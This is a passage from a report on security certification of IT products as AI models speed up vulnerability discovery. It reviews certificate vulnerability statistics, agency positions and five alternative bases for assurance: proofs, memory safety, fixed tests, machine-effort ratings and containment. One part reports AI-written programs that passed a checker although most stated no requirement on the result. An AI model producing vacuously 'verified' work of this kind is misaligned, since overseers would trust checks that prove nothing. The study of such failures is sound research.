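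The software matched 684 certificates to records in the database, and 362 of those had at least one known vulnerability, with 3,114 vulnerabilities in total. The 362 are about 7% of all certificates and 53% of the matched ones. The true share is probably between these figures, because many products have no record in the database, and products may be more likely to get one when somebody reports a flaw.

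About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification. The other 41% were already public, but the laboratories didn't necessarily miss them, since the developer may have fixed them in the certified version. In about 40% of cases, a vulnerability affected a product while its certificate was valid.

These figures leave out smartcards, for which the researchers found only two distinct vulnerabilities, affecting 23 certificates. This low count is weak evidence that smartcards have few flaws, because the card industry doesn't use the public catalogue as its main way of reporting them.

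Janovsky and colleagues also tested whether products certified at higher levels had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities while their certificates were valid. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (higher levels always go with lower counts or severity) through 0 (no relationship) to 1.

| Requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
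| Overall level (EAL) | −0.02, not statistically significant | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Control of product versions and changes | −0.08 | −0.35 |

Products certified at higher levels had somewhat less severe vulnerabilities but hardly fewer of them. The researchers call the link with severity strong, though a correlation of −0.34 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Severity was as closely linked to version and change control as to vulnerability analysis, so the link may reflect careful developers or simpler types of product rather than the laboratory's attacks.

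The study doesn't show how many ratings were wrong, because the researchers didn't calculate each vulnerability's attack potential and their software couldn't tell whether the flaw was in the part of the product the laboratory had evaluated. The data predate the models that now find flaws in bulk, so the share disclosed after certification may have grown since.

Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates to certificates for products in which someone had found a vulnerability after certification. One developer left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the user guidance to keep it switched off. Another took three years to fix three vulnerabilities that had been public before the original certification. Several argued that the flaws were outside the evaluated part of the product but gave their reasons only in confidential reports.

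Public vulnerabilities seldom seemed to cause early withdrawals. Of the 43 certificates found to have lasted less than a year, only two had a known vulnerability. Most of these records predate the EUCC, which has applied since February 2025, so its stricter duties may change the pattern.

### How buyers read a certificate

A security certificate means that a laboratory has checked a particular configuration of a product against claims that the developer wrote down. In a November 2026 interview, Mariia Bakhtina, a researcher in the Masaryk group, says that "certified" sounds to most people like a verdict that the product meets every necessary criterion (Zorz, 2026, *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*). Buyers commonly take it to mean that the product has no vulnerabilities.

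Bakhtina advises a buyer to look first for the exact version, the assurance level, the evaluated configuration and whatever the document leaves out of scope. That search could take a purchasing manager more than an hour because the documents can run to about 100 pages. It still wouldn't show what vulnerabilities people have found since the evaluation or whether the certificate is still active.

A certificate's scope can make it almost irrelevant to a buyer's situation. Janovsky and colleagues describe a network camera that was certified on the assumption that attackers had no chance of connecting a malicious device to the local network. The laboratory therefore probably didn't test the camera's network connection. A buyer who puts that camera on an office network may face the attack that the evaluators left out.

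### What agencies have said and changed

When Anthropic announced its AI model Mythos Preview, Claudia Plattner, president of Germany's BSI, said she expected "upheavals in dealing with security vulnerabilities", according to dpa's *Germany’s cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026). BSI had not yet tested the model but had discussed it with the developers. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that in October Plattner called the AI industry's voluntary commitments insufficient. Both statements are about AI and security in general, not the validity of certificates.

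BSI has sounded more confident about certificates. According to a February 2026 headline listed in CloudComputing-Insider's *Bundesamt für Sicherheit i.d.Informationstechnik*, BSI believes certification remains reliable after software updates. Under the EUCC rules, that depends on whether the update goes through an approved route.

The European Commission's December 2025 amendment to the rules defines minor and major changes, specifies the possible results of a reassessment, and requires ENISA to publish the security target of every certified product. Publication makes it easier for buyers to find out what the laboratory evaluated. But the amendment keeps the five-year limit and doesn't require a reassessment when attack tools improve.

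ICCC's *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products* (2026) is the abstract of a talk at the Common Criteria conference in Rome on 1 October 2026. It gives two reasons why the usual process is under strain, but doesn't describe the more radical new procedure that its title suggests. First, developers now use AI to build products that are too complex for human evaluators to analyse with the usual resources. Second, patching is less effective because attackers can use AI to compare the old and new versions within minutes and discover new vulnerabilities.

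Malacario and colleagues at Italy's cybersecurity agency propose a formula for estimating attack potential that would speed up the sorting of new vulnerabilities, though it does not account for improvements in AI. They also cite other researchers' work on collecting evaluation evidence automatically as developers change a product. This could reduce the paperwork for a re-evaluation, but the laboratory would still have to search the new version for flaws.

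## What could assurance rest on instead of attacker effort?

Repeated testing and faster re-evaluation still measure attacker effort, so they have to keep up with every improvement in attackers' tools. A certificate could instead rest on a proven property of the program, on the absence of a whole class of flaw, on a fixed list of tests, on a stated amount of machine search, or on a limit to the damage a break-in can do.

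### Machine-checked proof

A machine-checked proof shows that a program has a property for every possible input. The method, called formal verification, needs a mathematical specification of what the program should do, a model of how the program runs, and a proof that the model meets the specification. A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, checks every step of the proof.

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from encryption software. A function finds the remainder of x after division by 3,329. Because division is slow, it multiplies x by 1,290,168, drops the last 32 binary digits to get the quotient, and subtracts 3,329 times the quotient from x. For x = 5,000, the quotient is 1 and the result is 1,671. The theorem is that for every x below 6,658, the function returns the right remainder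 and never fails. The proof has to show that the product can't exceed the largest number the computer can hold, that the subtraction can't go below zero, and that the result is the remainder. The theorem doesn't cover larger values of x, so any code that calls the function has to keep x below 6,658.

If the assumptions hold, a thousand AI agents can't find an input that breaks the theorem. They have to attack the assumptions instead.

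The best-known verified system is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that keeps programs apart. According to the seL4 project, its proofs rule out buffer overflows, memory leaks and several other common errors, though not in every configuration. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that the work took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the parts that people must still trust, including about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code. The proofs also assume that the hardware behaves as modelled and that no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory. The proof that secrets don't leak doesn't cover timing, which attackers can sometimes use to infer a secret.

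Language models have made proofs much easier to produce. They suit the work because a wrong proof does no harm. The checker rejects it and the model tries again, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*. Ho and colleagues verified parts of SymCrypt, the library that handles encryption in Windows. At first, one component of an algorithm took them about six months. By September 2026, an agent could specify, write and verify a whole new algorithm in about a week, with a few days of human review.

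Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a larger project with the company Theorem. The project started from the test harnesses in OSS-Fuzz. Fuzzing had tried only a sample of inputs, but Claude proved that each program doesn't crash on any input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points in 123 libraries and took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that they total about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

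These proofs cover less than a buyer might think. Each applies to a single-threaded program compiled for RISC-V processors, with a fixed amount of memory and a model of Linux. Most servers and phones have Intel, AMD or Arm processors, so they run different compiled programs. Each proof shows that the program exits without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, but a library that meets this standard could still accept a forged signature.

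In a Google DeepMind project that covered stronger properties, AI agents verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions, according to *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026). EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the agents took four weeks to write about 6.5 million lines of proof about a small test program that sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages. It adds that people still have to trust about 26,000 lines that define the security properties and the processor's behaviour, and that the project left out key generation, which the secrecy of every message depends on.

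### Where proofs fail

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is deciding what to prove. Their company sells verification, but experiments support their argument. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result is not negative, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes.

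Vempaty and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs for a checker, using another team's method. The checker accepted 99.1% of the programs on one set of tasks, but 94.7% of those accepted contained no requirement on the result. Vempaty and colleagues' own system does require one, yet 11% to 15% of the programs it verified still failed hidden tests.

Flaws also turn up in code outside the verified part. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzers and a Claude agent attacked a compression library that AI agents had written and proved correct. In 105 million runs, they found no memory errors in the library's code, but they did find one in the software that runs Lean programs, which every such proof assumes is correct. They also found a way to crash the code that reads archive files, which nobody had verified.

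Customers may think a vendor has proved more than it has. In February 2026, Symbolic Software (2026) accused Cryspen, a vendor of verified cryptography, of ignoring four of six reported vulnerabilities in its libraries. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Cryspen's Bhargavan (2026) wrote that vendors need to be precise about what they have verified, and the company began revising its documentation. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to name the properties they have proved. A certificate based on proof would have to name those properties and list the assumptions behind the proof for the laboratory to check.

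A correct proof about an unchanged program stays valid when attack models improve. Patching the program makes the proof out of date, so somebody has to repair it and run the checker again. Agents now do much of that work, so proofs could suit products with monthly updates better than a three-month re-evaluation does. Program size is still a limit, and *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as the lower-risk projects.

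### Memory-safe languages and memory tagging

Developers can also rule out a class of flaw without proving anything about their own program. In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the compiler rejects code that could use memory after releasing it, and the running program stops if it tries to read past the end of a list. Programmers can switch off some of these checks in sections marked "unsafe", which need separate review. Elsewhere, the guarantee holds against attackers of any skill, provided the compiler and the language's libraries are correct.

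Google has measured the effect on Android. The Hacker News (2025) reports that memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. In 2025 they made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time, compared with an industry norm of 70% (Google, 2025). Google also found a thousand times fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities per line in Rust than in C and C++. Researchers have had less time to search the Rust code, so that ratio may shrink.

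Writing new code in Rust doesn't seem to take Google's engineers more work. They withdraw Rust changes a quarter as often as other changes and spend 25% less time reviewing them. But the Android Open Source Project's *Memory safety* says that over 70% of Android's existing code is memory-unsafe and that rewriting all of it isn't feasible.

The total fell anyway because, as Google (2024) explains, vulnerabilities have a half-life. Most are in new or recently changed code, and the number in old code shrinks as people find and fix them. If nobody had added new flaws, a drop from 223 to 50 in five years would correspond to a half-life of about 2.3 years. But that rate depends on how hard people searched. OpenBSD's 27-year-old flaw went unfixed for many half-lives, so old code may be less safe than this half-life suggests.

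Hardware memory tagging protects old C and C++ code without a rewrite. The processor gives every 16 bytes of memory one of 16 tags and puts the matching tag on the pointer to them. If the two tags differ, the processor can stop the program. A stray access to memory with a random tag gets through about one time in 16, so an attacker who can keep trying needs about 16 attempts on average. Tagging therefore works best when somebody notices the crashes that failed attempts cause.

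Neither technique stops logic flaws, where a program runs normally but breaks its own rules, for instance by letting the wrong person read a file. zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 1* reports that AI agents found seven bugs, including a complete failure of access control, in a cryptography library that Cloudflare writes in Go, another memory-safe language. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways to look for logic flaws with language models and reports that the simplest ones worked best. A product written in Rust therefore still needs protection from attackers who use AI.

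### Fixed tests

The US scheme, run by the National Information Assurance Partnership, uses specification-based evaluation, which replaces the laboratory's open-ended attack with fixed tests. For a firewall that makes encrypted connections, for example, the evaluator presents an expired digital certificate and confirms that the firewall rejects it. The scheme accepts products only against protection profiles it has approved, and its certificates carry no EAL. Laboratories still look for publicly known vulnerabilities, usually at AVA_VAN level 1, but they don't estimate how long an expert would need to find a new one.

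The buyer gets cheaper, faster results that are easier to compare between laboratories, and a new AI model can't make those results false. If the firewall rejected the expired certificate in March, the same version in the same configuration will reject it in December.

But the buyer learns very little about unknown flaws. The network program in Example A could pass every test in its profile and still contain its flaw. The pass would still be correct, but it would not help a buyer who wants to know whether an attacker can break in. Eurosmart's objection to push-button testing also applies, because anybody can read the list of tests and concentrate on what it omits.

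Fixed tests are more useful when the requirements limit many attacks at once. A profile could require a memory-safe language for any code that handles network data, or a proof for the cryptography, and the laboratory would confirm that the product meets the requirement. AI can help write new tests faster, but government and industry groups still have to agree on them.

### A rating in machine effort

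A certificate could also record the search, for example: "No exploitable flaw found in version 3.0 after $X of search with model Y on date Z." Cryptographers have long expressed a key's strength as the amount of computation needed to break it. They can count the guesses an attacker needs, but there is no equivalent way to count the runs needed to find an unknown flaw.

A laboratory could estimate a limit from its failures. Suppose each run costs $20, as in Anthropic's OpenBSD search, and the laboratory wants to certify that an attacker with $2,000 has at most a 5% chance of finding an exploitable flaw. The attacker can afford 100 runs. If every run succeeds with probability p, then

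chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

which stays below 5% if p is below about 1 in 1,950. To be 95% confident of that, the laboratory needs about 5,840 runs without a success, which cost $117,000. Whatever budget the certificate names, the laboratory has to spend about 58 times as much.

The certificate would expire as prices fall. The table keeps the attacker's budget at $2,000 and uses CERT-EU's estimate that each generation of models cuts the price tenfold.

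| Price of an equivalent run | Runs for $2,000 | Highest chance of success consistent with the laboratory's result |
|---|---|---|
| $20, on the day of the certificate | 100 | 5% |
| $10 | 200 | 10% |
| $2, one generation later | 1,000 | 40% |
| $0.20, two generations later | 10,000 | 99% |

If prices fell tenfold every six months, the limit would double to 10% in under two months. The laboratory would then have to repeat the search or lower the budget stated on the certificate. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that a new model only makes the old search cheaper. A model that can find flaws its predecessor never found has a higher p, and the laboratory cannot infer a limit on that p from its failed searches with the old model.

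A modest search that finds no flaws is weak evidence of security, even on the day it is run. Snyk, which sells code-security tools, gave Claude Opus 4.7 almost no hints and asked it to look for vulnerabilities in four programs that each had a known one. It found one of the four, at an average cost of $0.92 to $1.52 per program. For the other three, a certificate that a search costing about a dollar had found no flaw would have been accurate but useless. A bigger budget helps, but when Category Labs formally verified parts of its blockchain software, it found bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed at a high effort setting.

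Researchers already state machine effort when they test models, as AISI does with its token limit for each task, but this describes the test and doesn't rate the product under attack. zkSecurity comes closer to a claim about a product, because it is building an agent meant to search a customer's code until other AI tools can find no more bugs in it. To turn that goal into a rating, a scheme would have to specify the model, the budget, the date and a rule for when the rating expires.

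Such a rating would at least include the attacker's budget, which the CEM leaves out. A buyer could compare that budget with what a break-in would be worth to a thief.

### Limiting the damage

Containment assumes that an attacker will break some component. The claim is that the break won't give the attacker much, or won't last long.

Isolation divides a product into compartments, each with only the access it needs, as Firefox's sandbox does for web pages. An attacker who takes over one compartment needs a second flaw to get further. If an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a usable flaw in each of two independent layers, the chance of getting through both is 1%. If AI raises the chance per layer to 50%, the chance of getting through both rises to 25%. The second layer then only halves the risk instead of cutting it tenfold.

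A barrier that has been proven correct doesn't weaken when automation makes vulnerabilities easier to find. Developers can run large, unverified programs in separate compartments on top of the seL4 kernel, which has been proven to keep them apart. They still have to set each compartment's access rights correctly and verify any driver whose device can write directly to memory.

Fast updates shorten the time that attackers can use a known flaw. They can't help until a fix exists, and by November 2026 maintainers had fixed only 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The fix then has to reach users. Google describes a 90-day window for patching Android as standard in the industry, although Google can move faster when necessary. Attackers with AI may need only hours to exploit a flaw.

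Detection, too, is useful only if defenders respond in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run against AISI's unwatched Zero Energy network took about five hours. A security team that reads its alerts the next morning would have been too late, while an automatic system that disconnected the first suspicious computer might have stopped the attack. An evaluator could start an attack inside the product and time the response. The result would depend on the attacker's skill, since a skilled attacker triggers fewer alerts, and on the customer's staff, whom Common Criteria laboratories don't assess.

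### The five compared

A developer can combine these methods. A firewall could use Rust for the code that reads network traffic, proofs for its cryptography, a verified kernel to separate the two, and fixed tests to confirm that its settings work. The laboratory could then focus its search on logic flaws and on the assumptions behind the proofs.

| Basis | Claim | Cost | Lifetime | Dependence on attacker skill |
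|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The program has a stated property for all inputs covered | 20 person-years for seL4; weeks for recent AI projects, plus expert review of specifications | Until the program changes or an assumption fails | None within the proof; attackers can still search for faulty assumptions and unproved properties |
| Memory safety | Safe code has no memory errors; tagging catches most of them in old code | Low for new code; rewriting all old code often isn't feasible | As long as developers keep to the rules | None for memory errors in safe code; some with tagging; full for logic flaws |
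| Fixed tests | The product passed the tests in its profile | Lower than an open-ended evaluation | Permanent for that version, but less informative as attacks change | None, because the result doesn't measure resistance to new attacks |
| Machine effort | A stated search found no exploitable flaw | About 58 times the attacker budget in the example | Perhaps months, or until a stronger model appears | High; a better model or method can defeat it |
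| Containment | Breaking one component does limited or brief damage | Extra engineering, continual patching and monitoring | As long as the barriers hold and staff keep up | Moderate; each barrier adds work, and a proven one adds the most |
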